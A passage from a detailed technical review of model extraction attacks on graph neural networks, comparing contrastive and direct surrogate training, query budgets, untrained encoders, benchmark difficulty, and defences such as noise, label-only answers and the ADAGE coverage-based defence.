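The contrastive surrogate lost fidelity only partly because it corrected the target's errors. The target's accuracy was 0.844, so the surrogate was 1.9 points more accurate, but the two disagreed on 11.2% of nodes. The surrogate corrected the target on at most 6.6% of nodes, and on at least 4.6% it disagreed with the target and was wrong.

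Contrastive training reduces fidelity more when direct matching already works very well. With a GraphSAGE target on PubMed, a GraphSAGE surrogate trained directly on embeddings agreed with the target on 96.7% of nodes. Contrastive training lowered agreement to 90.5%, nearly tripling the rate of disagreement, but raised the surrogate's accuracy from 0.853 to 0.858.

This pattern holds across most of the results for GAT and GraphSAGE targets. In the 72 comparisons from Type I attacks on these targets where the response was probabilities or embeddings, the two methods' accuracies were within one point of each other in 54, and the contrastive surrogate had lower fidelity in 64. The choice of method therefore usually made little difference for theft, where accuracy matters, but direct matching was almost always better for reconnaissance, where fidelity matters.

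Sometimes contrastive training improved neither accuracy nor agreement with the target. With a GAT target on Citeseer, it made the GIN surrogate slightly less accurate and raised its rate of disagreement with the target from 9.7% to 15.8%. The projection results are the main exception in the other direction, where contrastive training usually improved both measures.

The altered graphs, the projection head and the loss's insensitivity to length could each explain the drop in fidelity, but the study has no experiment that separates their effects. Joshi and colleagues' student models showed a similar trade-off between accuracy and resemblance to the teacher.

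### Problems with the published figures

Some of the figures cannot be right. As the first section explained, two models' accuracies limit how often they can agree. In the Type II attacks on Coauthor Physics, the GAT target had an accuracy of 0.941 and one direct surrogate had 0.945, so the surrogate's fidelity must have been at least 0.886, but the table gives 0.826. Another direct surrogate, in the last row of the table of cases above, had an accuracy of 0.859. Its fidelity could have been at most 0.918, but the table gives 0.937.

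In the Type II results for ACM with a GIN target, the contrastive figures for projections are identical to those for probabilities in all nine columns, and both rows are labeled "Prediction". One row is presumably a copy of the other, so the study may not report the real results for projections.

Podhajski and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and these raise further doubts. In the headline case on Amazon Photo, the direct surrogate had an F1 score of 0.725 but an accuracy of only 0.525, an unusually wide gap. Contrastive training raised F1 by 11 points, compared with 36.8 points for accuracy. The paper's text also differs slightly from its table for this case, giving an accuracy gain of 35.8 points and a starting fidelity of 0.463.

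These errors affect only a few of the 324 comparisons, and correcting them would not change the overall pattern. They are a reason to trust the totals more than any single case and to ignore differences of a point or less, especially since each figure is based on only three runs.

### Half the queries

Podhajski and colleagues also claim that their attack needs fewer queries. To test this, they shrank the query graph on Citeseer, with a GIN target, and compared the contrastive surrogates with the best direct surrogate trained on the full query graph (30% of the dataset's nodes).

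When the target returned embeddings or probabilities, the contrastive surrogates matched or beat that baseline in both accuracy and fidelity with half as many queries. When it returned projections, the GAT surrogate did too, but the GIN and GraphSAGE surrogates needed close to the full number of queries.

Citeseer with a GIN target was a favourable setting for contrastive training in this test. With the full query graph and embeddings, it beat direct training by 6 to 10 points of accuracy and 2 to 8 points of fidelity, so the attacker could drop many queries and still stay ahead. With a GAT target on the same graph, the contrastive surrogates had lower fidelity than the direct ones even with every query, and halving the number of queries would be unlikely to close that gap.

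The test also omits direct matching with fewer queries. The baseline is a single score at 30%. If direct surrogates lose little accuracy at 15%, they too might come close to that score with half the queries. Podhajski and colleagues report similar trends on their other datasets but publish plots only for Citeseer.

In this test, a smaller query graph also means fewer true labels for the classification head. The contrastive surrogate therefore matched the baseline with half the labels as well as half the queries, which makes the result slightly more impressive than it sounds. The test does not show how well the attack would work in a more realistic situation where the attacker has plenty of data but can make only a few queries.

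### Replications and later attacks

As of December 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the 2024 comparison or published a later attack on GNNs that trains the surrogate with a contrastive loss on the target's answers. Research on extraction has continued in other directions.

Some of the same researchers have moved away from the method. In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) describe an attack that obtains its encoder without querying the target and uses a small number of queries to train the classification head. These queries need to return only class labels, which they regard as the most common output of real services. They point out that both the contrastive attack and the method of Shen and colleagues depend on richer responses such as embeddings.

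*How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to an outside test. Its targets classify whole molecules and explain each answer by scoring how much each atom contributed to it. The paper compares its own attack with several earlier ones, including adapted versions of direct matching and of the 2024 attack.

Direct matching did somewhat better than the adapted 2024 attack across 15 comparisons, which covered seven sets of molecules and several target designs. It had the higher AUC in 11 of them and the higher fidelity in 8. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 50%. On NCI1, a set of molecules screened for activity against cancer cells, direct matching reached 80.4% fidelity with a GIN target, compared with 77.4% for the adapted attack.

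This is weak evidence against contrastive training, because the adapted attack may not have used it. Ma and colleagues write that they adapted the earlier paper's "data augmentation strategies", but they do not mention its loss. They also do not specify whether the adapted attack learned from the target's scores for each class, as their version of direct matching did.

If they did leave out the contrastive loss, their experiment is a rough test of altered graphs on their own, which the 2024 study lacks. The adapted attack is then most naturally compared with their simplest baseline, a surrogate that learns from the target's predictions on unaltered molecules. The attack's AUC was higher than the baseline's in 9 of the 15 comparisons, by up to 3.6 points, and lower in the other 6, by at most 1.1 points. Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Altering the graphs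 seems to have helped a little or not at all, which is unsurprising because removing one bond from a molecule can produce a different substance.

Ma and colleagues' own attack addresses that problem by using the target's explanations to find the atoms that contributed least to an answer, then removing some of them or changing the bonds around them. The target's original answer is more likely to hold for these altered molecules than for molecules altered at random. The attack also trains the surrogate to rank atoms by importance in the same order as the target. The surrogate's fidelity on NCI1 was 87.8%, and it did worse when the altered molecules were removed from training. But the attack uses a supervised loss and requires a target that provides explanations with its answers.

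*GraphIP-Bench*, by Zhao and colleagues, the largest benchmark of 2026, also does not settle how contrastive and direct training compare. It runs twelve extraction attacks on ten graphs under the same conditions. None of the attacks uses a contrastive loss, and none matches embeddings as Shen and colleagues do, because the benchmark's targets return only labels or confidence scores.

Even so, the strongest of these attacks exceeded 90% fidelity on most of the ten graphs with a medium number of queries. Simple methods from Wu and colleagues' 2020 study were among the best, so a more elaborate loss has little room to improve on them, at least for targets like these. However, the benchmark's default target may be easier to copy than the targets in the 2024 study because it is smaller. It is a GCN with 16 hidden units, while the 2024 targets had 128 in their first layer.

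The benchmark also includes two graphs with low homophily, where extraction was generally harder. The contrastive attack has no published results on such graphs. They would be a demanding test for it, since both its altered graphs and its reuse of the target's outputs work best when neighbouring nodes are alike.

### Whole-graph embeddings

Some targets return one embedding for an entire graph, such as a molecule, instead of one for each node. Nobody appears to have published results for contrastive extraction from such a target. Podhajski and colleagues suggested extending their method to whole graphs but did not try it. Ma and colleagues worked with whole graphs, but their targets returned predictions and explanations. *GraphIP-Bench* includes two whole-graph datasets, ENZYMES and PROTEINS, but uses the same kinds of attack on them as before.

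The closest evidence is Xu and colleagues' attack on GraphCLIP, a model whose embeddings describe the subgraph around a node. However, they tested only direct matching.

In some ways, a whole-graph target is more like an image encoder than like the targets in the 2024 study, since each input gets one embedding and the negative pairs come from separate inputs. Attacks on image encoders may therefore be a useful guide to how the loss would behave. They are a worse guide to the alterations, because altering a molecule is more likely than cropping a photograph to change the correct answer.

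The attacker would also need to reconsider the temperature. Suppose each batch has 64 graphs, the surrogate matches the target perfectly on one of them, and every negative pair has a similarity of 0. At the 2024 study's temperature of 1, the positive pair would make up about 2% of the loss's denominator, so the loss would still behave much like plain cosine matching. At a temperature of 0.1, it would make up over 99%, and the loss would concentrate on the graphs the surrogate still confused with one another.

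## How much the surrogate owes to the target

In their 2024 experiments, Podhajski and colleagues trained a GIN target that classified 81.9% of Amazon Photo test nodes correctly. A contrastive GIN surrogate trained on the target's embeddings classified 91.9% correctly. A perfect copy of the target would have scored 81.9%, so more accurate copying can't explain the extra ten points.

The attacker's own data probably explains them. The surrogate's classification head learned from true labels for 30% of the graph's nodes, while the target had labels for only 20%. The task wasn't especially hard, since GAT and GraphSAGE targets reached 92.0% and 90.2% with the same amount of data as the GIN target. The GIN target was weak, and the attacker already had enough data to train a better model.

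The two models agreed on 82.8% of nodes. Given their accuracies, the surrogate must have correctly classified between 55% and 75% of the nodes the target got wrong, and repeated the target's mistake on only 5% to 25% of them. The surrogate would be useful to someone trying to steal the target, but it is not obvious how much of its performance came from the target.

### The missing control

An experimenter could measure how much the surrogate's performance depends on the target by repeating the training without the target's responses. The query graph, the altered copies, the surrogate's design and the true labels would stay the same. In the loss, the surrogate's embeddings of a second altered copy would replace the target's responses, so the run would need no queries and the method would be almost the same as GRACE. The difference in accuracy between the two surrogates would measure what a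 thief gains from the target, and the difference in fidelity what a reconnaissance attacker gains.

Podhajski and colleagues did not report this control, and nobody else appears to have run it for contrastive extraction on graphs. *CITED* (2026), a paper about proving ownership, has a suitable design. It trains 15 surrogates on a target's outputs and 15 models that never query the target, using the same five architectures for both groups. But it compares the groups to test whether ownership signals survive extraction, not to measure what the surrogates learned.

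Two earlier studies made similar comparisons for other attacks. On images, an encoder trained without the target came within eight points of the copy made by StolenEncoder. On graphs, Wu and colleagues found in 2020 that adding the target's outputs raised fidelity by at most three points.

Models can also agree closely without copying. Klabunde and Lemmerich (2022), in *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks*, trained 50 GCNs and 50 GATs on each of seven graphs, changing only the random starting weights. Two models of the same design agreed on about 96% to 98% of nodes in five of the graphs, and on 90% to 93% in Citeseer and Amazon Computers. These models shared their training labels, which an attacker and an owner normally would not, so the figures are probably too high for a fair comparison with surrogates. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, where the models trained on different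 graphs, agreement on PubMed was 82%. The contrastive surrogates had 88% to 90% fidelity on PubMed with a GIN target and embeddings, which is between the agreement rates in these two experiments.

Comparing two papers gives a rough version of the accuracy control. Klabunde and Lemmerich trained their models on 20 true labels per class. In *CEGA*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained surrogates on a target's answers for the same number of nodes, chosen either at random or with a selection method described later in this section. Four graphs appear in both papers.

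| Graph | Labels or queries | GCN trained on true labels | Surrogate, random queries | Surrogate, selected queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor CS | 300 | 90.8% | 88.8% | 90.6% |
| Coauthor Physics | 100 | 92.7% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Amazon Computers | 200 | 81.0% | 83.8% | 86.0% |
| Amazon Photo | 160 | 90.8% | 90.2% | 92.0% |

The comparison is loose because Klabunde and Lemmerich took exactly 20 nodes from each class, used 500 more labelled nodes to decide when to stop training, and gave their models the whole graph. Small differences in the table therefore mean little. But the target's answers seem to have been about as useful for training as the same number of true labels, which suggests that the target mostly served as a source of labels.

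The target's labels can still be valuable. Wang and colleagues point out that labeling in biomedicine often requires an expert, and they present extraction partly as a legitimate way for researchers to obtain a model they could not afford to train. An attacker who starts with no labels gets all of them from the target, but the attacker in the 2024 study already has plenty and so has much less to gain.

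### Encoders without training

*On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, a later paper by Podhajski and colleagues, largely answers the question their first paper left open. The attacker gets an encoder without querying the target. In the inductive setting, the encoder keeps its random initial weights, and the attacker trains only the classification head.

A trained head on a GNN with random weights works better than one might expect, because much of what a GNN does requires no training. The worked example in the first section used no learned weights, and information still travelled from paper A to paper C. Random weights mix the numbers in each vector, but nodes with similar features and similar neighbourhoods still tend to get similar vectors. Where homophily is high, message passing also brings members of a class closer together. The trained head can then turn these vectors into predictions.

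Podhajski and colleagues also mention a connection with the Weisfeiler-Lehman test, a procedure for telling graphs apart. The test repeatedly relabels each node based on its own label and those of its neighbours. A message-passing layer with random weights does something similar, so nodes in different surroundings usually get different embeddings.

The table compiled to support the idea contains results from the papers that introduced Deep Graph Infomax and BGRL. The untrained encoders in it still had a trained classifier on top.

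| Graph | Untrained encoder | Self-supervised encoder | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 93.3 | 94.0 | 0.7 |
| Amazon Photo | 92.0 | 93.1 | 1.1 |
| Coauthor Physics | 93.7 | 95.7 | 2.0 |
| Amazon Computers | 86.5 | 90.3 | 3.8 |
| PubMed | 69.6 | 76.8 | 7.2 |
| Citeseer | 61.9 | 71.8 | 9.9 |
| Cora | 69.3 | 82.3 | 13.0 |

Training the encoder added 13 points on Cora but less than one on Reddit, a large graph of forum posts. Podhajski and colleagues attribute the difference to the setting. They class Cora, Citeseer and PubMed as transductive, which means the encoder can adapt to the test nodes' connections during training, and the other graphs, including Reddit, as inductive.

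The number of labels is probably a better explanation. The standard split of Cora has 140 labelled training nodes, while Reddit's has about 150,000. A classifier with that many labels can find the useful directions in a messy set of embeddings, but one with only 140 needs embeddings that already separate the classes. BGRL's experiments on Photo, Physics and Computers were also transductive, yet training the encoder gained less than four points there. The attack paper's results fit this explanation as well, because the benefit of self-supervised training grew as the number of queries fell.

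If labels are what matters, the case for an untrained encoder is weakest with very few queries, which is where Podhajski and colleagues want to use it. On Reddit, an untrained encoder with the target's labels for 100 random nodes gave 76.9% accuracy, far below the 93.3% in the table.

### A hundred labels

In the inductive setting, the attacker runs the untrained encoder, a five-layer GCN, on their own graph and groups the embeddings into as many clusters as there are queries. The attacker then queries the target for the class of the node closest to each cluster's centre and trains the head on the returned classes. Choosing one node per cluster spreads the queries over the graph, so they cover more classes than a random sample would.

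With 100 queries to a GraphSAGE target on Coauthor Physics, this surrogate reached 91.2% accuracy and 92.7% fidelity, while the target's accuracy was 96.0%. Physics has five classes, so each label carries at most 2.3 bits of information, and the 100 labels together carry at most 232 bits. All other information in the surrogate came from the attacker's graph and the design of the GCN.

Podhajski and colleagues write that the previous best method needs about 5,000 queries, and embeddings as well as labels, to reach a similar accuracy. This exaggerates the improvement, because the earlier methods didn't need most of those queries either. When Podhajski's team gave them only 100 queries on the same graph, direct matching reached 90.6% and contrastive extraction 89.9%.

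The same experiment also gives the best available estimate of how much the target's embeddings help the surrogate. All the surrogates in the next table are GCNs that received 100 answers from a GraphSAGE target. The first three columns of results use random queries and differ mainly in where the encoder came from. Each cell gives accuracy, then fidelity.

| Graph (target's accuracy) | Untrained encoder | Direct matching | Contrastive extraction | Untrained encoder, selected queries |
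|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit (94.8) | 76.9 / 77.0 | 77.2 / 77.0 | 79.9 / 79.5 | 82.5 / 82.7 |
| Coauthor CS (93.9) | 74.2 / 74.5 | 77.7 / 78.7 | 78.0 / 78.1 | 78.4 / 79.2 |
| Coauthor Physics (96.0) | 86.0 / 87.8 | 90.6 / 91.6 | 89.9 / 89.1 | 91.2 / 92.7 |
| Amazon Photo (93.0) | 85.0 / 87.8 | 84.4 / 86.3 | 84.0 / 84.2 | 86.8 / 89.8 |
| WikiCS (72.5) | 63.0 / 71.4 | 64.9 / 81.0 | 64.0 / 70.0 | 65.5 / 73.6 |

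Training an encoder contrastively on the target's embeddings changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +3.9 points compared with leaving it untrained. Choosing the queries well, without any embeddings from the target, improved accuracy more than either extraction method on all five graphs. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which reached five points on Reddit. An encoder also can't learn much from 100 responses, so the target's embeddings may be more useful to an attacker who has thousands of them.

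WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles about computer science, is the exception. Direct matching reached 81.0% fidelity there, more than seven points above any other surrogate, although its accuracy was ordinary. This is the experiment's clearest sign that a surrogate learned something specific to its target. The result also contradicts the paper's claim that the new attack consistently beats the earlier ones on both measures. The contrastive surrogate had the lowest fidelity on WikiCS.

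The surrogate's design mattered more than the encoder's training in at least one case. On Amazon Photo, contrastive surrogates with their original architectures scored between 67.8% and 73.0% with 100 queries. Switching to the five-layer GCN raised the score to 84.0%, a far larger change than any in the table's Amazon Photo row.

In the transductive setting, the attacker trains the encoder on their own graph with LaGraph, a self-supervised method, and then selects queries in the same way. Podhajski and colleagues allowed only ten queries in this setting. On Citeseer, with a GCN target that was 72.1% accurate, a GIN surrogate trained only on the target's ten labels reached 37.8%. Self-supervised training on the attacker's unlabelled graph added about 25 points, bringing accuracy to 63.3%, and selecting the queries raised it to 65.6%.

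Even this paper lacks the decisive control, a surrogate trained on true labels. Every surrogate in it learned from the target's labels. A head trained on 100 true labels would probably be at least as accurate as one trained on 100 of the target's, because a target with 96% accuracy gets about four in every 100 wrong. Its fidelity to the target might be lower, but the experiments don't show by how much.

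### Easy benchmarks

An untrained encoder might do well because the test graphs are easy. If so, the results would be weak evidence about a commercial model whose encoder took real effort to train.

*Augmentations in Graph Contrastive Learning* (2021) found that untrained GNNs were competitive with trained ones on several popular datasets, and called such datasets inappropriate for judging contrastive methods. Khanna, Gökmen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Contrastive Learning versus Untrained Baselines*, compared four contrastive methods with simple alternatives on seven small collections of graphs. One alternative used only the number of nodes in each graph and some statistics about how many edges those nodes had. Every contrastive method did worse than an untrained or simple alternative on at least some of the collections.

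Khanna and colleagues then tested the encoders on predicting which of about 41,000 molecules inhibit HIV. Contrastive training overtook the untrained encoder only after about 4,000 training graphs, and its lead levelled off at around two points. On artificial graphs, where they could control the difficulty, contrastive training was ahead at every size in the hardest version of the task. Both experiments involve classifying whole graphs, so the threshold doesn't carry over to classifying nodes. But they suggest that a good encoder helps more when there is more data or the task is harder.

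Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that connections in a graph can be natural and still not help with the task. For example, a paper's text might predict its field better than its citations do. They want every benchmark to include a baseline that uses only node features.

The surrogate's accuracy on Coauthor Physics might not be very impressive, because keywords alone may be enough to classify most physicists. When Podhajski and colleagues removed every edge from the data, they still reported 95% accuracy for the target, compared with 96% originally. The surrogate depended more on the edges, and its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 77.3%, presumably because an untrained encoder does little except average over neighbours.

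An earlier paper on image models, *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), found that copying worked well when the target and the surrogate both started from publicly available pre-trained networks. It worked less well when the owner had designed and trained the target from scratch for its task. In the first case, the attacker could get much of the target's ability from the public networks rather than from the target.

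The objection about benchmarks also applies to contrastive extraction. Its published successes come from the same kinds of graphs, and on three of them (Physics, Photo and PubMed) simple methods already do well with few labels. If a valuable encoder is hard to replace with a random one, it may also be hard to copy, but experiments on these graphs can't test either possibility.

### Accuracy without the target's decisions

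A surrogate that learned little from its target may be useful for theft but should be worse for reconnaissance. This is hard to see in the overall fidelity figures, because they include many nodes that any competent model would classify correctly.

In *Dagger*, Song and colleagues measured fidelity separately on boundary nodes, where the target's two highest class probabilities differ by less than 0.2. These nodes matter most to an attacker who wants to fool the target, because a small change to the input can change its prediction. With a GCN target on Cora, their surrogate agreed with the target on 73.7% of all test nodes but only 32.9% of boundary nodes. Choosing at random between the target's two most probable classes would give 50% agreement on average. Song and colleagues describe the boundary results as outstanding, which is true only compared with most of the other attacks they tested.

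Podhajski and colleagues treat a high p-value on McNemar's test as further evidence that their surrogates resemble the target. But the test uses only the nodes that exactly one model classifies correctly, and checks whether one model is right on significantly more of them than the other. Suppose two models each make ten mistakes on 70 nodes, never on the same node. They disagree on 20 nodes, yet the test finds no difference. With a sample of only 70, the size used in the paper, a high p-value is weak evidence even that the models are equally accurate.

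Fidelity can also be high where accuracy is low. In *GraphIP-Bench*, Zhao and colleagues report that the strongest attacks reached at least 93% fidelity on AmazonRatings, a graph of products labelled by rating, where their GCN classified only about 42% of nodes correctly. If the attacked target had the same accuracy, the surrogates must have repeated its wrong answers on at least half of all nodes, which looks much more like copying than the Amazon Photo case does.

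Two models can make the same mistakes without one having learned from the other. In Klabunde and Lemmerich's experiments on PubMed, when one model misclassified a node, an independently trained model of the same design gave a different answer only 6% to 8% of the time. Some mistakes follow from the data and the type of model, so any similar model will make them. A surrogate's fidelity is evidence that it learned the target's particular mistakes only if it exceeds the fidelity of a comparable model trained without the target's answers.

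### Realistic access

Song and colleagues give their attacker much less access than the 2024 study does. The attacker gets only labels, for 5% of the nodes, and knows only the edges between those nodes.

On a sparse graph, that leaves hardly any structure. A typical node in Cora has about four neighbours, and the chance that none of them falls in a 5% sample is about 81%. The target then has to classify most of the queried nodes from their features alone, which makes its predictions less accurate. Predictions also start to differ between target designs, so a surrogate has less chance of matching an unknown target. On isolated nodes in Amazon Computers, the predictions of some pairs of designs matched only 51% of the time. A small sample can also miss whole classes. With one of the targets on Cora, the queries returned no examples of one class and only one of another.

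Dagger adapts to this in two phases. In the first, the surrogate computes a representation from each node's own features before spreading it along the available edges, so isolated nodes still get a useful representation. It also trains on artificial mixtures of nodes from different classes. In the second phase, the attacker freezes the encoder and retrains the head with extra weight on rare classes. Neither phase uses a contrastive loss or more than one label per queried node.

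With 135 queries on Cora, the surrogate reached 71.8% accuracy and 73.7% fidelity. The best earlier attack in that comparison reached 64.3% fidelity with 686 queries. The later Podhajski study's own GCN target for Cora, trained on the standard 140 true labels and the full graph, was 83.3% accurate. The two models were trained on nearly the same number of labels, so the missing edges may have lowered the surrogate's accuracy more than the lack of true labels did.

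Song and colleagues also examined the code of earlier attacks and found that most of it lets the attacker use the full graph when querying, even where the papers describe tighter limits. They conclude that the field has underestimated how serious extraction is under strict limits. Their finding could equally mean that earlier papers overestimated the threat, since fidelity measured with the full graph may be lower without it.

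Choosing queries carefully partly makes up for the lost access. Wang and colleagues select nodes in rounds, starting with a few random ones. In each round, they train a temporary surrogate and rank the remaining nodes in three ways. PageRank, a measure of how central a node is in the graph, favours representative nodes. The temporary surrogate's uncertainty favours nodes near the borders between classes. A diversity score favours nodes unlike those already queried. They give centrality more weight in early rounds, when the temporary surrogate is still poor.

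With 20 queries per class, CEGA's fidelity was 2.0 to 4.6 points higher than random selection's across six graphs. On Amazon Photo, CEGA reached 95.3% and random selection 93.3%. Uncertainty was the most important of CEGA's three rankings, and removing it cut fidelity on DBLP from 78.5% to 65.1%. But uncertainty can be harmful when used alone. In Podhajski and colleagues' comparison of selection methods on Physics, picking the most uncertain nodes gave 56.4% accuracy, far below random selection. With few labels, a model may be uncertain about unusual nodes whose labels do little to improve its predictions for the rest.

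CEGA's gains depend heavily on the setting. Its centrality ranking requires the attacker to know the graph's structure. In Song and colleagues' experiment on Cora with a GCN target, a version of CEGA that received only labels reached 28.4% fidelity, about the same as querying an artificial random graph. In the 2026 benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, CEGA was the most query-efficient attack on graphs with high homophily, but it was unstable on Amazon Computers, where its fidelity averaged 54.1% at the largest budget, compared with 90.8% in the original paper.

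That benchmark is the best guide to how much querying is enough, because it tests every attack with the same queries at each of five budgets, from 0.05 to 1 times a standard amount. Each graph has separate nodes for training, validation, testing and querying. The experiments also vary whether the attacker has real features, real edges, both or neither.

Fidelity rises quickly at small budgets and flattens at medium ones. On Amazon Computers, one of the simple attacks from 2020 reached 51.0% at the smallest budget, 67.3% at twice that budget, and 80.5% at twenty times it. A query cap would therefore have to be low to make much difference, and might inconvenience ordinary customers before it hindered an attacker. Strong attacks lost little when the attacker lacked either the features or the edges.

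Target models were better protected on graphs with low homophily. On RomanEmpire, where only 29% of edges join nodes of the same class, the strongest attacks reached 77% fidelity at a medium budget. DeFazio and Ramesh's attack, which implicitly assumes that neighbours are alike, dropped to 21.9%. An untrained encoder would probably struggle on such a graph too, because averaging over unlike neighbours makes the classes harder to tell apart. Podhajski and colleagues did not test a graph of this kind.

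This research documents no theft of a deployed graph model. *GraphIP-Bench* refers to a common pattern "in every reported instance" of such attacks, but it names no company or product as a victim, and the attacks it cites are academic. Wang and colleagues remark that earlier work has rarely discussed real-world settings. The lack of reported thefts is only weakly reassuring, because an attack that needs 100 ordinary-looking queries could easily go unnoticed.

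## Defences that change or limit the target's answers

An owner can try to prevent extraction by making every answer less informative, or by giving worse answers to customers who seem to be copying the model. Both approaches can harm honest customers, so a defence is worth using only if it harms the surrogate much more than it harms them. Researchers have mostly tested these defences on surrogates trained by direct matching or on class labels. In the studies discussed here, contrastive surrogates were tested only against random noise and random label changes.

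### Random noise

The simplest defence adds random noise to each number in an embedding. The noise usually comes from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ that the target model's owner chooses.

Podhajski and colleagues tested this defence against their contrastive attack on ACM, with a GIN as both target and surrogate. The surrogate lost little accuracy, even when σ was high. Shen and colleagues had already found much the same for direct matching, so the contrastive loss may have little effect on how well the attack withstands the defence.

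Accuracy is a weak test of this defence because the classification head trains on true labels, which the noise doesn't change. Fidelity would better measure how much of the target's behaviour the surrogate learns despite the noise.

Surrogates can also average noise away. A GNN gives similar outputs to nodes with similar features and neighbours, so training has to fit their noisy answers together. If a 128-dimensional embedding has a norm of 10, adding noise with σ = 5 to each dimension reduces the cosine similarity between the original and noisy versions to about 0.17. If 100 nodes share that embedding, the average of their noisy answers has a similarity of about 0.87 to the original. A customer who needs an answer about one node has nothing to average, so constant noise can hurt honest users more than attackers.

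Direct matching benefits from this averaging too. No experiment here isolates whether contrastive training adds further tolerance, so the following is inference. The negative pairs should be fairly robust because, at the attack's temperature of 1, the push is spread over so many of them that noise in any one hardly matters. But each node has only one positive pair, so the noise in that pair's answer enters the loss in full.

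The attacker reuses one stored answer for every altered copy of a node, so the noise in that answer doesn't cancel out across copies. The copies might still help the attacker indirectly, because a surrogate can memorise the error in a node's answer more easily if the node looks the same on every pass, and masking half its features makes that harder.

More noise eventually stops extraction, but it also makes the answers much less accurate for honest users. In *ADAGE*, Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2026) found that, on ACM, noise with σ = 0.05 lowered accuracy by about one percentage point for both a GAT surrogate and an honest user. With σ = 5, the surrogate's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 36.3%, and the honest user's from 89.9% to 37.0%. The paper describes this as a test on embeddings, but some figures in the table are identical to the paper's results for class probabilities, so it is unclear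 which kind of answer the noise affected.

### Rounding and label-only answers

Rounding removes fine differences between class probabilities. If a service can return only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for each class, then 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 become 1/3, 1/3 and 0. The attacker no longer learns the target's confidence in each class, and neither the attacker nor an honest customer can tell which of the first two classes had the higher probability.

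A label-only service goes further and returns only the most likely class, without its confidence score or the ranking of the other classes.

The contrastive loss usually relies on a separate response for each node, but when the target returns only labels, all nodes with the same label get the same response. An attacker could encode the labels as vectors and use the loss anyway, but if 300 nodes share a label, the positive pair can never make up more than 1/300 of the denominator in the direction that compares a surrogate embedding with all the responses. The surrogate could still learn to separate classes, which ordinary training on labels achieves more simply, but it would learn nothing from the target about differences within a class.

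Returning only class labels blocks contrastive extraction as published, but many other attacks need only labels. This defence also doesn't help a company that sells embeddings, because labels can't replace the embeddings its customers buy to build their own classifiers or search tools.

In *GraphIP-Bench*, Zhao and colleagues measured how much accuracy honest users lose to such defences. The table averages the protected model's accuracy over eight of the benchmark's ten graphs. Returning only the label doesn't change the predicted class, so the label-only row roughly shows the accuracy of an undefended model. The average leaves out Computers and Photo. On those graphs, accuracy with label-only answers and with light noise differed by 9 and 6 points, which suggests that it varied a good deal for reasons other than the defence.

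| Defence | Average accuracy | Largest loss compared with label-only |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 66.0% | – |
| Light noise | 65.6% | 1.8 points (OGBN-Arxiv) |
| Heavy noise | 64.8% | 2.5 points (CiteSeer) |
| Rounding to two bits | 60.9% | 14.9 points (CiteSeer) |
| Gradient redirection | 65.9% | 1.3 points (OGBN-Arxiv) |
| PRADA | 55.6% | 39.4 points (Cora) |
| Adaptive misinformation | 39.1% | 38.6 points (Cora) |

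Rounding reduced accuracy more than either level of noise did, probably because it creates ties between the leading classes. For an owner who sells only classifications, returning only labels seems better than rounding probabilities, since it reveals less and preserves the model's predicted class.

The benchmark's general conclusion is that most defences do little to stop extraction. But the benchmark includes no embedding services or contrastive attacks, so its results don't show how well these defences would protect embeddings.

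### Detecting suspicious queries

The last three defences in the table come from research on other kinds of model. PRADA flags a customer's queries when their distribution differs from normal use. Adaptive misinformation gives misleading answers to queries that look suspicious. Gradient redirection changes the returned probabilities to steer a surrogate's training in the wrong direction. Zhao and colleagues group it with the detection methods, although it works by changing answers.

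Detection can greatly reduce the target's accuracy when it mistakes honest queries for attacks. PRADA roughly halved accuracy on Cora and RomanEmpire but did not reduce it on CiteSeer, PubMed or AmazonRatings. Adaptive misinformation reduced accuracy on every graph. An owner would need to know in advance whether PRADA would reduce accuracy on their graph, and the benchmark offers no simple rule for predicting this. The two graphs with the largest losses differ in homophily, which is high in Cora and low in RomanEmpire.

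Contrastive extraction should be harder to detect on graphs than on images. Cont-Steal sends the target a long stream of altered images, while the graph attack queries each node once, unaltered. The nodes also come from the same dataset as the target's training graph, so individual queries would look ordinary. The number of queries and the range of nodes they cover might still reveal the attack.

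### ADAGE

ADAGE, which Xu and colleagues presented at the ASIA CCS security conference in June 2026, tracks how much of the graph each customer's queries cover and makes the answers worse as that coverage grows. (They are not the Xu and colleagues who copied GraphCLIP.) This is because an honest customer usually asks about one part of the graph, while an attacker needs answers from all over it.

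ADAGE builds on B4B ("Bucks for Buckets"), a 2023 defence for image encoders by Jan Dubiński and colleagues. B4B estimates how much of the space of possible embeddings a customer's queries have covered, and adds more noise as coverage grows. ADAGE adds noise in the same way but uses the structure of the training graph to measure coverage.

Before offering the service, the owner divides the training graph into communities, which are groups of nodes with more connections to one another than to the rest of the graph. The owner then averages the embeddings in each community to find its centre. When a query arrives, ADAGE computes the node's embedding, finds the nearest centre and marks that community as covered by the customer. The fraction of communities covered, $u$, sets the size of the disturbance. For embeddings and class probabilities respectively, the published settings give

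$$\sigma = 10^{-6}\big(10^{\,6u/\beta} - 1\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{1 + e^{10(1-2u)}} .$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise that ADAGE adds to each number in an embedding, and ρ is the chance that it swaps the probability of the predicted class with that of a random class. The owner chooses β, the coverage at which σ reaches 1. For two-dimensional projections, ADAGE adds the noise to the embeddings before projecting them. On ACM, where β is 40%, the formulas give these values:

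| Communities covered | Noise on embeddings (σ) | Chance of a swapped class |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00003 | 0.03% |
| 20% | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| 30% | 0.03 | 1.8% |
| 40% | 1 | 12% |
| 50% | 32 | 50% |

An honest user notices almost no change at 20% coverage but gets useless embeddings at 50%. The next table shows accuracy when the target returned embeddings and both models were GATs. The honest user queried one community at a time, and the ranges cover three communities. The last column gives the lowest score possible from always guessing the most common class.

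| Graph | Target | Surrogate, no defence | Surrogate with ADAGE | Honest user with ADAGE | Constant guess, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
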